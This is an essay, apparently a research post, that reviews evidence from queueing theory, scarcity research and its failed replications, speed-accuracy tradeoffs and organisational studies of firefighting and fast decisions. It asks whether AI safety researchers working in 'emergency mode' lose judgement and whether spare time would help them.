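The best load depends on how quickly tasks lose value while they wait. Suppose a finished task is worth *v*, less *c* for every hour between its arrival and its completion. If a person's load is *ρ* and a task takes *S* hours on average, then *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) tasks are unfinished at any moment, on average. The person therefore produces *ρv*/*S* − *cρ*/(1 − *ρ*) of value per hour, which is highest when *ρ* = 1 − √(*cS*/*v*). The best load is 90% if a task loses 1% of its value in the time it takes to do one task, 80% if it loses 4%, and 60% if it loses 16%.

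Urgency can therefore be a reason to keep more time free. A policy adviser whose advice loses its value within days shouldn't fill her week with reports that could wait until June. This applies only to urgent work that arrives unpredictably. An engineer with one large, known project and a fixed deadline has almost no queue, so the formula gives him no reason to keep time free.

Some parts of people's work behave like these queues. *Waiting time, load factor, and queueing theory* (2018) uses the example of how long someone takes to answer an email as they get busier, which the model fits fairly well. But the model assumes that the worker never speeds up, slows down or refuses a task. *Docs Under Load* (Batt and Terwiesch, 2012) tested for these changes of pace in more than 100,000 visits to an American emergency department. Doctors and nurses in a crowded department might save time by doing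 fewer things for each patient or starting some tasks early, but they might also lose time by juggling patients and getting in each other's way. In *The Efficiency of Slacking Off* (Chan, 2015), emergency doctors near the end of a shift accepted fewer patients and spent less time on those they accepted, at higher cost to the hospital.

A tired person may also slow down enough to cancel the gain from working extra hours. Someone who works 60 hours at 65% of their usual speed does 39 hours' worth of work, less than in a normal 40-hour week. So a person's output can peak when they work well below their maximum, as the commenter believed. But where it peaks depends on how quickly they tire, and queueing theory gives no reason to expect the peak at 60%.

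The queueing model also leaves out noticing. In it, an idle worker is useful only because they are available for the next task, whereas Raemon values idle time because that is when people have thoughts they weren't looking for.

### The empty operating room

Mullainathan and Shafir's best-known example of slack comes from a hospital in Missouri. The scheduling software company DayBack retells it on its blog. The hospital performed 30,000 surgeries a year in 32 operating rooms, and it booked every room in full. About 20% of its surgeries were unplanned, so staff kept having to reschedule patients who had waited weeks. They sometimes operated at two in the morning, and surgeons waited hours to begin two-hour procedures.

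The hospital then left one room unscheduled for unplanned cases. Total surgeries rose by 7 to 11%, the number performed after 3 pm fell by nearly half, and revenue went up. Staff had assumed that an empty room would be wasteful because nobody can predict an emergency, but they could be confident that some emergency patients would arrive, even without knowing which ones. The old timetable had been full before emergencies were added, so in practice the hospital had been planning to run over every day.

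One spare room can't be the whole explanation, though. A fifth of 30,000 surgeries is 6,000 a year, or more than 16 a day, which at two hours each would take over 32 hours of operating time a day. Other rooms must have kept taking many of the unplanned cases. HealthManagement (2007) reports that the same hospital, St. John's in Springfield, had 26 main operating rooms and 8 for outpatients, and was carrying out a broader strategy to improve its performance. Because the story compares one hospital before and after several changes, it is good evidence that overbooking was harmful but weaker evidence of how much the spare room helped.

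Other hospitals have had similar success by making demand less erratic. Eugene Litvak, who advises hospitals on patient flow, told Sarah Klein in an interview for the Commonwealth Fund, a health-care foundation, that planned and unplanned surgery need separate rooms and staff, so that rooms for planned surgery can run nearly full while the others stay available. Boston Medical Center took similar steps and almost eliminated delays and cancellations in planned surgery, according to Undark (2019). Cincinnati Children's Hospital spread its planned operations more evenly and discharged patients more efficiently, after which quality of care improved while occupancy rose from 76% to 91%, Rutherford reports in *IHI's Hospital Flow Professional Development Program*.

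This fits queueing theory, in which people wait because arrivals and task lengths vary. If both were perfectly regular, people would wait only once the system was completely full. A team that makes its work more predictable, for instance by agreeing review dates months ahead, therefore needs less spare time to absorb shocks, but it doesn't gain any time for noticing things.

### Too much slack

Spare capacity costs money. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Be the Solution* (2023) calls unfilled operating-room time costly and inefficient, and says surgeons should release any slots they can't fill so that others can use them. It also says that building some slack into the schedule is vital.

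People also waste spare time. C. Northcote Parkinson, a British historian, joked in 1955 that work expands to fill the time available for it, and some readers of Mowshowitz's post recognised themselves in this. One said he was productive and happy when busy and working within a structure, but neither when he had slack. Another realised he had been pursuing slack too hard. He avoided commitments to keep his weekends free and then did very little with them, yet he felt most alive in sailing races, where one clear goal took all his attention. He suggested keeping most constraints loose and choosing one or two to push against.

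These are a few people describing themselves, and perhaps they were happier when busy because they enjoyed what they were doing. But their experience fits research on organisations. A 1996 study by Nitin Nohria and Ranjay Gulati of departments in two multinational companies found that innovation was highest at intermediate levels of slack. They argued that managers with nothing to spare can't risk experiments that might fail, while those with plenty to spare become lax about stopping bad ones. A survey like this can't prove that slack caused the difference, and a corporate department isn't much like an AI safety group.

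If the same curve holds in AI risk work, the value of more slack depends on how much people already have. In 2017 Raemon had the impression that many organisations he knew had about minus 10% slack, because they had committed to more than their staff could do. A free month would probably help them, but the reader with the empty weekends might do better to join a project with a deadline.

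## Scarcity, tunnelling and the bandwidth tax

Mowshowitz left the psychological case for slack to Mullainathan and Shafir's 2013 book. Critics of emergency mode need a similar theory to explain why losing slack would narrow people's attention. Mullainathan and Shafir believe that a shortage of any resource, whether money, time or calories, changes how people think. If they are right, a farmer in debt, a lawyer with too many cases and a safety researcher who thinks there are two years left all have versions of the same problem.

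They start from the idea that scarcity captures attention. Someone with plenty of money buys groceries and forgets about them, while someone with very little may think about this month's rent all day. They expect this to have several effects:

1. People use the scarce thing more carefully.
2. They neglect whatever lies outside the immediate problem. Attending to the scarce thing at the expense of everything else is called tunnelling.
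3. They borrow too much from the future, because they see what they gain today and overlook what it will cost them.
4. They have less mental capacity for everything else, including tasks unrelated to the shortage. Mullainathan and Shafir call this loss the bandwidth tax.

Any of these claims could be true without the others. A researcher with too little time might write a tighter paper and overlook nothing important, in which case emergency mode would have helped her. Psychologists also test the claims separately. *Revisiting evidence for an attentional tunneling effect caused by scarcity*, for example, treats tunnelling and the bandwidth tax as separate proposals, and divides tunnelling into improved focus and neglect of other things.

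### Games with too few shots

In *An exercise in self-replication* (2019), Shah, Mullainathan and Shafir reran five experiments they had published in 2012. Most of the originals had between 60 and 150 players, while the reruns had between 876 and 1,439. In each game, the experimenters gave some players a small budget and others a large one, and called them "poor" and "rich" regardless of their real income.

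One game resembled Angry Birds, in which players fire a slingshot at targets. Poor players had three shots per level and rich players had 15. Some players could borrow extra shots, but each one used up two shots from their remaining supply. Three other games limited time instead, using the format of Family Feud, a television quiz in which contestants guess the most popular answers to survey questions. Poor players had 15 seconds per question and 300 seconds in total, while rich players had 50 seconds per question and 1,000 in total. In the last game, a version of Wheel of Fortune, players had few or many guesses and then took an unrelated test of attention.

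| Measure | 2012, poor | 2012, rich | Rerun, poor | Rerun, rich |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical time spent aiming the first shot of a level | 3.2 s | 2.3 s | 3.3 s | 2.5 s |
| Points per shot, without borrowing | 2.31 | 1.67 | 2.42 | 1.91 |
| Share of shots borrowed | 24% | 2% | 20% | 3% |
| Share of seconds borrowed | 22% | 8% | 29% | 8% |
| Gain from seeing the next question early (standard deviations) | −0.04 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
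| Correct answers on the later attention test | 45.1 | 52.9 | 44.1 | 42.0 |

The gain in focus held up well in the rerun, where poor players took about a third longer to aim and got about a quarter more points from each shot. Dietmar Fehr, Günther Fink and Kelsey Jack found something similar outside the laboratory. They gave farmers in Zambia a household item and offered to swap it for another of about the same value. People tend to keep what they already have, so they swap less often than their preferences alone would predict. The farmers made this mistake less when money was tighter. This suggests that people who are short of something often make better decisions about it.

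Borrowing also reappeared in the rerun, and it lowered poor players' scores. If a poor Family Feud player borrows five seconds on each question and has to give back ten, each question uses up 25 of her 300 seconds, and she runs out of time after 12 questions instead of 20. Poor players who could borrow on these terms scored about 0.9 standard deviations lower than poor players who couldn't borrow at all. Those who borrowed without interest still scored half a standard deviation lower, presumably because the first answers to a question come quickly and later ones slowly. Being able to borrow harmed rich players much less.

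The reruns confirm that people with small budgets borrow at ruinous rates, but leave open whether scarcity causes this by narrowing their attention. A rich player with 50 seconds will often run out of ideas before she runs out of time, so she has little reason to borrow. If everyone plays each question until they are satisfied, the poor will borrow more even if scarcity has no effect on how they think. Shah and colleagues rejected this explanation in 2012 because poor players seemed more engaged. In a shooting game, for example, the poor aimed more carefully from the first shot. In the rerun, the difference on that shot shrank to about 6% and was no longer statistically significant. The poor still aimed longer over the whole game, but players with 15 shots per level have less reason to be careful.

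The evidence for neglect held up less well. In 2012, poor players who aimed more carefully also went on to borrow more, with a correlation of 0.34. Shah and colleagues took this to mean that concentrating on the present level made players forget later ones. In the rerun, the correlation was −0.007. They had also shown some Family Feud players the next question in advance, so that players could decide when to move on. This had helped rich players but not poor ones. In the rerun, the benefit to the rich mostly disappeared, and the difference between the groups could easily have been chance. Shah and colleagues still think the idea deserves more testing, citing an eye-tracking study in which Tomm and Zhao found that people facing financial scarcity looked more at information about money and missed other information.

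Even when people ignore something, they may be right to. *Tunneling, cognitive load and time orientation and their relations with dietary behavior*, a review of research on diet and money trouble, includes a study in which researchers went shopping with 18 people in poverty and interviewed them. The shoppers put price and preference ahead of nutrition, which the review lists as a sign of tunnelling. But someone with $30 for the week has to attend to price. To establish tunnelling in the harmful sense, researchers would need to show that shoppers overlooked something they would have wanted to notice, such as a cheap food that was also better for them. Similarly, a safety researcher who stops reading about everything except her own experiment may have tunnelled, or may have correctly judged that the rest could wait.

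### Car repairs and sugar cane

The bandwidth tax became famous through a different set of experiments. In *Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues (2013) asked shoppers at a New Jersey mall to imagine that their car had broken down and that the repair would cost either $150 or $1,500. While the shoppers thought about what they would do, they took Raven's matrices, a set of visual puzzles common in IQ tests, and a second test that required them to press keys against their first impulse.

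With the cheap repair, richer and poorer shoppers did about equally well. With the expensive one, the richer shoppers did just as well but the poorer ones did much worse. Mani and colleagues found the same in two more versions with about 100 people each. In one, they paid shoppers 25 cents for every correct answer, and the poorer ones still earned 18% less. In the other, people finished deciding about the car before taking the tests. The effects were between 0.88 and 0.94 standard deviations, which is very large for a prompt of a few sentences about a hypothetical car.

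In the second part of the research, Mani and colleagues tested each of 464 sugar-cane farmers in Tamil Nadu, India, before and after the annual harvest that provides most of their income. The share who had recently pawned belongings fell from 78% before the harvest to 4% after it, and the share with loans fell from 99% to 13%. The farmers solved 4.35 of ten puzzles on average before the harvest and 5.45 after it. They also became faster and more accurate on a test of self-control.

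Tiredness and hunger don't seem to explain the farmers' lower scores at the first test. The 316 farmers who had already finished harvesting by then, and were only waiting for the mill to pay them, improved just as much. In an earlier pilot, 188 farmers spent slightly more on food before the harvest than after it. Physical signs of stress, such as blood pressure, were higher before the harvest but didn't account for the difference in scores.

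Mani and colleagues compared the effect in the mall study to losing a full night's sleep, or about 13 IQ points. The effect on the farmers was about three-quarters as large, or closer to 10 points.

Critics responded within months. Mani and colleagues had split the shoppers at the median income and compared the two halves, which throws away information, since someone just above the median counts as just as rich as someone on $160,000. Wicherts and Zand Scholten (2013), in *Comment on "Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function"*, reanalysed the puzzle scores using each shopper's own income. In none of the three main experiments did the expensive repair now hurt poorer shoppers significantly more than richer ones. (The p-values were 0.08, 0.32 and 0.16, and researchers usually look for less than 0.05.)

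Wicherts and Zand Scholten also thought the second test was too easy. It was designed for children, and more than half of the richer shoppers got 11 or 12 of the 12 questions right. The expensive repair may have distracted richer shoppers too, but if the test couldn't measure how well they did without distraction, their scores wouldn't show the drop. The two critics concluded that money worries might affect everyone, including the rich. They also found it odd that the farmers showed no sign of improving with practice, as people with little schooling usually do on these puzzles.

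In *Response to Comment on "Poverty Impedes Cognitive Function"*, Mani and colleagues (2013) replied that the effect remained when they used actual incomes across their experiments, and that neither easy tests nor practice explained their results. A hundred farmers tested for the first time after the harvest scored about as well on the puzzles as those taking them for the second time. An online textbook chapter, *Scarcity*, adds that they recovered the effect in the mall by pooling three experiments, which raises questions about how robust it is. Pooling was legitimate because the three results leaned in the same direction, but an effect as large as a lost night's sleep shouldn't need it. The true effect in the mall was therefore probably much smaller than 13 points.

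### Testing the bandwidth tax again

The first independent retest of the theory came in 2018, when Colin Camerer and colleagues repeated social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. From Shah and colleagues' 2012 paper they chose the first game, Wheel of Fortune. In the original experiment, poor players did worse than rich players on an attention test after the game, even though they had made fewer guesses, and Shah and colleagues inferred that intense concentration had worn them out. Camerer and colleagues couldn't reproduce this result, which prompted the reruns. In Shah and colleagues' own rerun, the poor did slightly better than the rich. They suggested that the rich might have been more tired because they had solved many more puzzles. That may be right, but the rich had also solved many more puzzles in the original experiment, and they still did better on the attention test.

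O'Donnell, Dev and colleagues (2021) tested the wider research on scarcity in *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*. They began with 198 articles that cited the 2012 games, narrowed them to those they could test online, and repeated 20 studies with two and a half times as many people as the originals. Four gave a significant result, and three of those involved reminding people of a financial constraint and then asking them to make a decision about money or shopping. Sixteen of the 20 had smaller effects than the originals, and six had effects in the opposite direction. They concluded that, in this set, reminders of scarcity had little influence on cognitive ability.

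The failures included work by the theory's founders. FORRT's *Empirical audit and review and an assessment of evidentiary value in research*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists an experiment from Mani and colleagues' 2013 paper among the targets, and that experiment was not one of the four successes. According to FORRT's *Money in the Mental Lives of the Poor*, O'Donnell and colleagues also failed to reproduce an experiment on how money figures in the thoughts of the poor, using a sample of about 1,400 people. That is a problem for the theory's most basic idea, that scarce things capture attention. But the team ran its studies only online, and most created a feeling of scarcity for a few minutes. They couldn't revisit the farmers, and they acknowledged that real scarcity probably has many consequences.

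Researchers who studied real shortages of money also disagree. One group of economists surveyed members of two American internet panels with household incomes of $40,000 or less, randomly assigning them to take the survey shortly before or shortly after payday. People surveyed before payday had less cash but did about as well on the cognitive tests. In *Scarcity and Cognitive Function around Payday*, Mani, Mullainathan and colleagues argue instead that cognitive load increases as payday approaches, and that minor changes in cash flow can have big psychological effects. Perhaps both are partly right and payday brings too little relief to affect test scores. People who earn $20,000 a year still have to worry about rent the day after they are paid, whereas the farmers went from nearly all being in debt to almost none.

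A trial in India provides better evidence for the theory. Supreet Kaur, Mullainathan and colleagues studied low-income factory workers who were paid per piece, and gave some of them part of their wages early. These workers used the money to clear debts and buy essentials. They then produced about 7% more and made fewer careless mistakes, and the gains were concentrated among those who had been most short of money. Total pay was the same for everyone, so the early payment changed only how short of money the workers were. Careless mistakes are also a more meaningful outcome than a puzzle score, since they cost these workers money. *From financial scarcity to risk and time preferences* cites a study in which a loss of income similarly predicted weaker attention and impulse control among Brazilian farmers.

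*Financial scarcity and cognitive performance* (De Almeida and colleagues, 2024) combined 256 results from 29 datasets, covering 111,852 people. It found that people with too little money scored 0.43 standard deviations lower on cognitive performance on average, equivalent to about 6 IQ points. Education explained about 60% of that gap, leaving 2 to 3 points. *The Impact of Financial Resources on Cognitive Performance* (Szecsi, Kolumban and colleagues, 2025) describes the review's findings as mainly correlational, with some experimental. Correlational findings can't distinguish a person whose money trouble is clouding their thinking from one who left school early and has earned little ever since.

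People in serious money trouble probably think somewhat less clearly while it lasts, and they likely recover some of that clarity when it ends. The effect appears to be much smaller than 13 IQ points. There is little reason to believe that a brief reminder of scarcity, or a few minutes of it, makes people noticeably worse at thinking in general.

### From money to time

People who work on AI risk are mostly not poor, but they feel short of time. Mani and colleagues defined poverty broadly, as a gap between what someone needs and the resources they have to meet those needs. By that definition, a well-paid researcher who sees ten years of work to do in two is poor in time. *Consequences of scarcity* similarly starts from the premise that even wealthy people often feel short of something, and that felt and actual shortages are thought to affect the mind in very similar ways. Critics need that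 similarity to hold in order to apply the research to AI risk, but hardly anyone has tested it over a period as long as a month.

Very few of these experiments made time scarce. The main ones are the three Family Feud games, in which poor players had five minutes in total. Time-poor players borrowed far more than time-rich ones and did worse as a result. In one version, borrowing reduced the time available for every later question. In the rerun, the poor players' allowance shrank by about 9% of its original size with each question, compared with 2% for the rich, and the poor players didn't cut back as their debts grew. O'Donnell and colleagues also repeated a study of whether feeling short of time explains the hourly wage people say they would accept. That study was not among the four that replicated, and it had little to do with judgement.

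The borrowing games fit one part of the critics' argument rather well. Salamon worried that people were borrowing from the future by giving up sleep, friends and exercise, and players in these games borrowed on terrible terms when they could. Poor players did best when the rules prevented borrowing, which suggests a practical remedy. A team could make a similar rule for itself by fixing its holidays in advance and refusing to give them up.

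However, players in the games knew exactly how many seconds they had, and the experimenters never stopped a game early. If a game could end without warning after any question, saving seconds for question 20 would make less sense, and some of the borrowing that looks foolish in the laboratory would be reasonable. People with short AI timelines believe they are in roughly this position, but the games can't show whether they are right.

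Players also had a very good map, in Salamon's sense. They knew that answering questions earned points, so when they concentrated on the current question they were working on the right thing. In AI risk work, the critics mainly fear that people will concentrate on the wrong project and fail to notice. The game that comes closest to this situation let players preview upcoming questions, and its result was among the weakest in the rerun. This research therefore gives the least support to the claim that matters most for strategy.

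Most of this evidence also covers short periods. The shoppers thought about their cars for minutes, the Indian workers benefited from early wages over weeks, and the sugar-cane farmers' scores changed over four months. Someone who joined the field in 2022 and has felt rushed ever since has felt that way for four years. People may get used to a chronic shortage and stop thinking about it, or the strain may build up until they can't think about anything else. The experiments don't show which is more likely. De Almeida and colleagues' review covers people with long-standing shortages, but it can't separate the effects of the shortage from those of everything else in their lives.

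Scarcity of money is also harder to escape than scarcity of time. A tenant can't stop owing rent for a week, while a researcher can usually decline a project or go away for a weekend. That should make scarcity of time easier to bear, but a weekend away won't make AI any safer, just as a payday doesn't end poverty. The richer shoppers could ignore a $1,500 repair because they could afford it, but nobody has enough money to remove the danger from AI.

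The scarcity research gives a reason to treat long hours and constant alarm as separate problems, which critics of emergency mode usually don't do. In Mani and colleagues' account, the farmers did worse because worries about money kept intruding, not because they were too busy. If worry is what reduces bandwidth, an engineer who works 60 hours a week, enjoys it and rarely thinks about extinction would lose less of it than a colleague who works 35 hours and lies awake thinking about the attack on Hugging Face. More free time may only give the colleague longer to worry, so slack would help mainly when it comes with some relief from the fear.

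It also gives critics a reason to drop their strongest claim, that people who feel short of time lose 13 IQ points, which this evidence doesn't support. It does support the narrower claims that people on tight budgets often borrow at bad rates, and that serious, lasting worry about money seems to make people a little more careless. Some of the damage from emergency mode needs no theory of scarcity, because people who work through the night actually lose sleep, which Mani and colleagues used only as a comparison.

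A funder could test the rest fairly directly by copying the trial in India. Suppose it plans to give 60 safety researchers an extra paid month free of deadlines during the next year. It could choose at random who gets the month first, as Kaur and colleagues did with wages, and compare the two groups while the second is still waiting. Recording how many researchers changed or abandoned a project would be more useful than paper counts, which would be a poor measure of noticing. Reviewers who don't know which group each researcher was in could then judge whether the change was an improvement.

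## Time pressure and complex decisions

Researchers who study scarcity have seldom put people under time pressure, but psychologists have studied hurried decisions for more than a century. In 1911 Henmon showed people two lines of slightly different length and asked which was longer. When he sorted the answers by how long people had taken, he found an orderly relation between speed and accuracy. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) traces the research from there and notes that bumblebees and house-hunting ants face the same trade-off.

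### Deciding on less evidence

Psychologists who model quick choices mostly assume that people gather evidence piece by piece and commit once one answer is ahead by a required amount, called the threshold. People who set a low threshold decide sooner but are more likely to choose wrongly after a short run of misleading evidence.

Suppose an engineer wants to know which of two training methods makes an AI model more honest. Her experiments are noisy, so each one has only a 60% chance of favouring the better method. She keeps running them until one method is *k* results ahead. Her chance of picking the better method is then

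*P* = 1/(1 + (2/3)ᵏ),

where 2/3 is the ratio of misleading results to correct ones (0.4/0.6). The better method gains only 0.2 of a result per experiment on average, so she needs about 5*k*(2*P* − 1) experiments.

| Lead she requires | Chance of picking the better method | Average number of experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 |
| 3 | 77% | 8 |
| 5 | 88% | 19 |
| 7 | 94% | 31 |
| 10 | 98% | 48 |

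The first few experiments help her a lot and the later ones much less, so a low threshold isn't necessarily a mistake. Heitz reports that, for evidence of a given quality, one threshold earns people the most per unit of time, and that people in laboratory tasks come close to it. The engineer's best threshold depends on how long she must keep each choice before she can choose again. If a right choice gains as much as a wrong one loses, she does best by requiring a lead of three when she must keep the method for as long as ten experiments take, and a lead of seven when she must keep it for as long as a hundred take.

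All of this assumes that she learns something from each new result. If her experiments favoured the better method only half the time, she could run them for a year and still do no better than a coin toss. People who understand their situation very poorly may be in that position, and they need a different kind of evidence more than extra time with the evidence they have.

Ratcliff and McKoon found that simply telling people to answer quickly rather than accurately reduced how much information they required before answering. An atmosphere of emergency might have the same effect on a safety team, even in a week when waiting would do no harm. But the participants were choosing between two answers on a screen, which is much simpler than deciding on a research plan.

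### When a simpler method is good enough

A funder with eight grant proposals and eight criteria has a harder problem. She could score every proposal on every criterion, multiply each score by the criterion's importance, and add up the results. Or she could simply pick the proposal that does best on the most important criterion. Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, counted the elementary steps in each method, such as reading a number or comparing two of them. For a problem of this size, the full method takes about 400 steps and the shortcut about 170.

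They then simulated ten methods on thousands of random problems, some with a limit on the number of steps. They gave a method 1 if it chose as well as the full method does with unlimited time, and 0 if it did no better than picking at random. These are the scores for four of the methods:

| Method | Unequal criteria, no limit | Unequal, 100 steps | Unequal, 50 steps | Similar criteria, no limit | Similar, 100 steps | Similar, 50 steps |
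|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.28 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Pick the best on the top criterion | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Add up the scores, ignoring importance | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Drop options that fall short, one criterion at a time | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

When one criterion mattered much more than the others, the shortcut got 90% of the benefit for well under half the work. Under the tightest limit, the full method did worse than any of the shortcuts, because it examined the first options thoroughly and ran out of time before reaching the rest. Payne and colleagues concluded that people who are very short of time should learn at least a little about every option.

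The shortcuts did so well partly because some options were worse than another option on every criterion. Payne and colleagues also ran problems without such options. With unlimited time, the accuracy of adding up the scores then fell from 0.89 to 0.41 when the criteria were of similar importance, and from 0.67 to 0.27 when they weren't. Picking the best option on the most important criterion still scored 0.90 when one criterion dominated. Experienced people in AI safety mostly choose from lists like these, because someone has usually removed the hopeless ideas already and each remaining plan has some advantage over the others. A shortcut will work nearly as well for them as careful weighing only if one consideration outweighs the others and they know which one it is.

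Payne and colleagues also ran an experiment in which sixteen Duke University students chose among sets of four gambles, with the payoffs and probabilities hidden behind boxes on a screen. The students could open one box at a time with a mouse, which let the experimenters record what they looked at and for how long. Without a time limit, students in pilot studies took about 50 seconds per choice. When they had only 15 seconds, students opened about 17 boxes per choice instead of 35, and looked at each for about half a second instead of two-thirds. They spent a slightly larger share of their time on the most likely outcome (40%, up from 37%). They also tended to switch to comparing all the gambles on one outcome before moving to the next, although this shift was weaker.

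In another experiment, ten students had 25 seconds. They sped up too, and there were hints that they focused on the most likely outcome, but they didn't change their method. Payne and colleagues suggest that people under pressure first work faster, then leave out information, and change their approach only when neither is enough. They based this sequence on two small experiments, but it seems plausible. If it is right, people can leave out information for a long time before they think of themselves as working differently.

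The students adapted quickly to time pressure, which is the most encouraging result for people in a hurry. In the first half of the session, those with a 15-second limit got only 33% of the possible improvement over random choice, compared with 63% for those without a limit. In the second half, students got 63% with the limit and 61% without it. After practice, the limit no longer hurt their performance, at least on problems that all looked alike.

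Slow decisions can also lead to worse outcomes. *When time is money* reports an experiment in which delay reduced what people could win. People told to aim for accuracy had lower expected payoffs than people told to save effort. How much harm delay does in AI risk work is a separate dispute.

### When to trust a quick judgement

Chess resembles strategy more than a set of gambles does, because players have to imagine positions that don't exist yet. Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) used a computer to check top grandmasters' games for errors, and found more in rapid games than in slow ones. They took this as evidence that grandmasters rely heavily on looking ahead, which takes time, and not just on recognising familiar patterns. Gobet, in *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, replied that the same data support theories in which recognised patterns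 guide the search.

Whatever the mechanism, experts can keep most of their strength when they hurry. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search* examined a leading grandmaster who played about six other grandmasters at once, with much less time per move than in a tournament. His rated skill was only slightly lower. However, this evidence comes from one extraordinary player who had spent his life on a game whose rules never change.

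The psychologist Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors in intuitive judgement, while his fellow psychologist Gary Klein had studied people who rely on it successfully, such as firefighters and intensive-care staff. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed that the quality of an intuitive judgement depends on whether the environment is predictable and whether the person has had a good opportunity to learn its regularities. Prompt feedback is a large part of that opportunity. A chess player whose attack fails finds out within a few moves, and she will meet similar positions hundreds of times.

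Someone who forecasts the effects of AI legislation has neither advantage, because laws differ, the technology changes between one law and the next, and years may pass before anyone can tell whether a law helped. A person can do this for twenty years and become fluent without becoming more accurate. Kahneman and Klein's test therefore applies to each kind of judgement separately, and it would be a mistake to trust someone's quick opinion on every subject just because they have earned trust on one.

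### The pull of trivial deadlines

Time pressure also affects which tasks people choose to do. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee gave people a choice between better-paid tasks and worse-paid tasks that seemed about to expire. People chose the worse-paid task more often when it looked urgent, even though it was not. Zhu's explanation, quoted by ATD (2018), the website of a professional association for trainers, is that people think so much about the time available that they lose sight of the results.

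This resembles tunnelling, but a limited time window was enough to cause it, without poverty or overwork. In an AI safety organisation, requests for comment, conference deadlines and arguments on social media all have short windows, while almost nothing forces anyone to ask whether the main project still makes sense. People could easily spend a year on tasks with short windows and feel that they had been responding to an emergency. The experiments used small rewards, though, and a director choosing between a newspaper interview and a strategy review has more reason to stop and think than a volunteer choosing between two short tasks.

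More time also has drawbacks. Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *The Mere Deadline Effect*, found that people given a longer deadline infer that the task must be harder, even when the deadline's length is unrelated to difficulty. According to Medical Xpress (2018), they may then put the task off or give up on it. So an organisation that responds to the pull of trivial deadlines by setting no deadline for its important work may never finish that work.

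### How firefighting feeds itself

Organisations can also create their own emergencies. In product development, "firefighting" means the unplanned use of staff to fix problems found late. *Understanding Fire Fighting in New Product Development* (Repenning, 2001) presents a formal model of firms that run several projects at once, and concludes that firefighting can reinforce itself. Engineers rescuing this year's product neglect the early work on next year's, which then needs rescuing too.

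As a simplified example, suppose a team has 100 working days each quarter. It needs 60 to finish the current project, provided the team prepared that project properly, and 30 to prepare the next one, which leaves ten spare. Each day of preparation the team skips adds two days of work to the following quarter.

Now an emergency takes 15 days. The team uses its ten spare days and skips five days of preparation. Next quarter it needs 70 days to finish the project, which leaves exactly 30 for preparation, and it is back to normal the quarter after.

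If the emergency takes 25 days, the team has to skip 15 days of preparation. Next quarter it needs 90 days to finish its project and has only 10 left to prepare. The quarter after that, finishing takes all 100 days and nobody prepares anything. The next project then needs 120 days, which the team doesn't have. Although the emergency happened only once, the team can no longer recover without dropping a project or getting help. In this example the tipping point is an emergency of 20 days, and a team with more spare days could recover from a longer one.

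Repenning thinks that organisations with several projects are far more susceptible to this than people appreciate, and that ordinary planning of the whole portfolio is necessary but not enough to prevent it. The example suggests why, since the team's plan was feasible until something unexpected happened. Small safety organisations often run several projects with the same few people. If they all drop their work for a month after something like the attack on Hugging Face, they may still be dealing with the effects the following spring.

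Fast decisions can similarly create pressure for even faster ones. In *The speed trap*, Perlow, Okhuysen and Repenning (2002) describe this pattern at an Internet start-up they observed for 19 months. The firm emphasized fast decisions, and each quick commitment left it in a position where it had to act quickly again. It eventually went bankrupt, but that isn't strong evidence against speed, because many Internet start-ups failed in those years, presumably including some that decided slowly. The observations are better evidence that quick decisions led to further quick decisions. Someone who announces a policy proposal before working out the details, for example, soon has to answer journalists' questions about those details, and may commit to the answers just as hastily.

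### Fast decisions that went well

Kathleen Eisenhardt found nearly the opposite at eight makers of small computers, each with between 50 and 500 employees. *Making Fast Strategic Decisions in High-Velocity Environments* (1989) is based on interviews with every member of their top management teams in 1984 and 1985, when the technology and the competition were changing so fast that information was often out of date. She traced major decisions at each firm, such as whether to form an alliance or develop a new product. Four firms took between six weeks and four months to decide, while the other four took between six and eighteen months.

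Many scholars had assumed that executives decide quickly by considering fewer options and doing less analysis. In the firms Eisenhardt studied, the fast teams considered more options than the slow ones and used at least as much information, often more. They followed current figures on their own operations and their competitors, and put less weight on forecasts. They also took advice in two layers, relying especially on experienced counsellors. Centralised decisions weren't necessarily fast. The fast teams had ways of settling disagreements, while an executive at one slow firm complained of a "frustrating amount of decorum". The fast teams also tied big decisions to each other and to detailed plans, which Eisenhardt thinks helped them cope with the anxiety of high-stakes choices.

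The fast firms also performed better. Eisenhardt drew her conclusions from the same eight cases that support them, so they needed testing elsewhere. Good managers may also be both quick and successful without the speed causing the success. Judge and Miller later confirmed that executives who weigh many alternatives at the same time decide faster, whatever the industry, but they found that speed went with better performance only in fast-changing environments.

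AI changes fast, so this evidence favours people who want AI risk work to speed up. It also fits Payne and colleagues' simulations, in which the methods that held up best under time pressure used some information about every option. People who compare five plans side by side can see what they would give up by choosing one, and they have a fallback if it fails.

Even so, the fast executives weren't in emergency mode. They could decide within weeks or months because somebody had been collecting figures every week beforehand. They also worked in firms that learned within a few quarters whether a product was selling. A safety organisation can count its papers, citations and meetings with officials just as promptly, but these counts don't show whether the danger has fallen. If it copies the fast firms, it might make quick, confident decisions based on the wrong measures.

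Time pressure doesn't always reduce creativity, but *Creativity under the Gun* (Amabile, Hadley and Kramer, 2002) found that people generally thought creatively less often on high-pressure days. The study analysed the daily work diaries of 177 employees, who belonged to 22 project teams according to Melymuka's *Beating the clock*. Creative Huddle's *Teresa Amabile* gives the difference as 45% compared with lower-pressure days, and adds that pressure may leave people feeling more creative than they are. If so, someone who remembers a hectic week as their most inventive may be mistaken.

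The exceptions had a lot in common. Goforth's *Time Pressure at Work* quotes a passage in which Amabile contrasts people "on a treadmill", who run all day between unrelated demands, with people "on a mission". Those on a mission were working hard towards an urgent deadline on an important project, were shielded from everything else, and understood why speed mattered. In Quartz's *Arbitrary deadlines are the enemy of creativity, according to Harvard research*, Amabile gives examples of such reasons, including a competitor about to release the same product, or a customer or society in desperate need.

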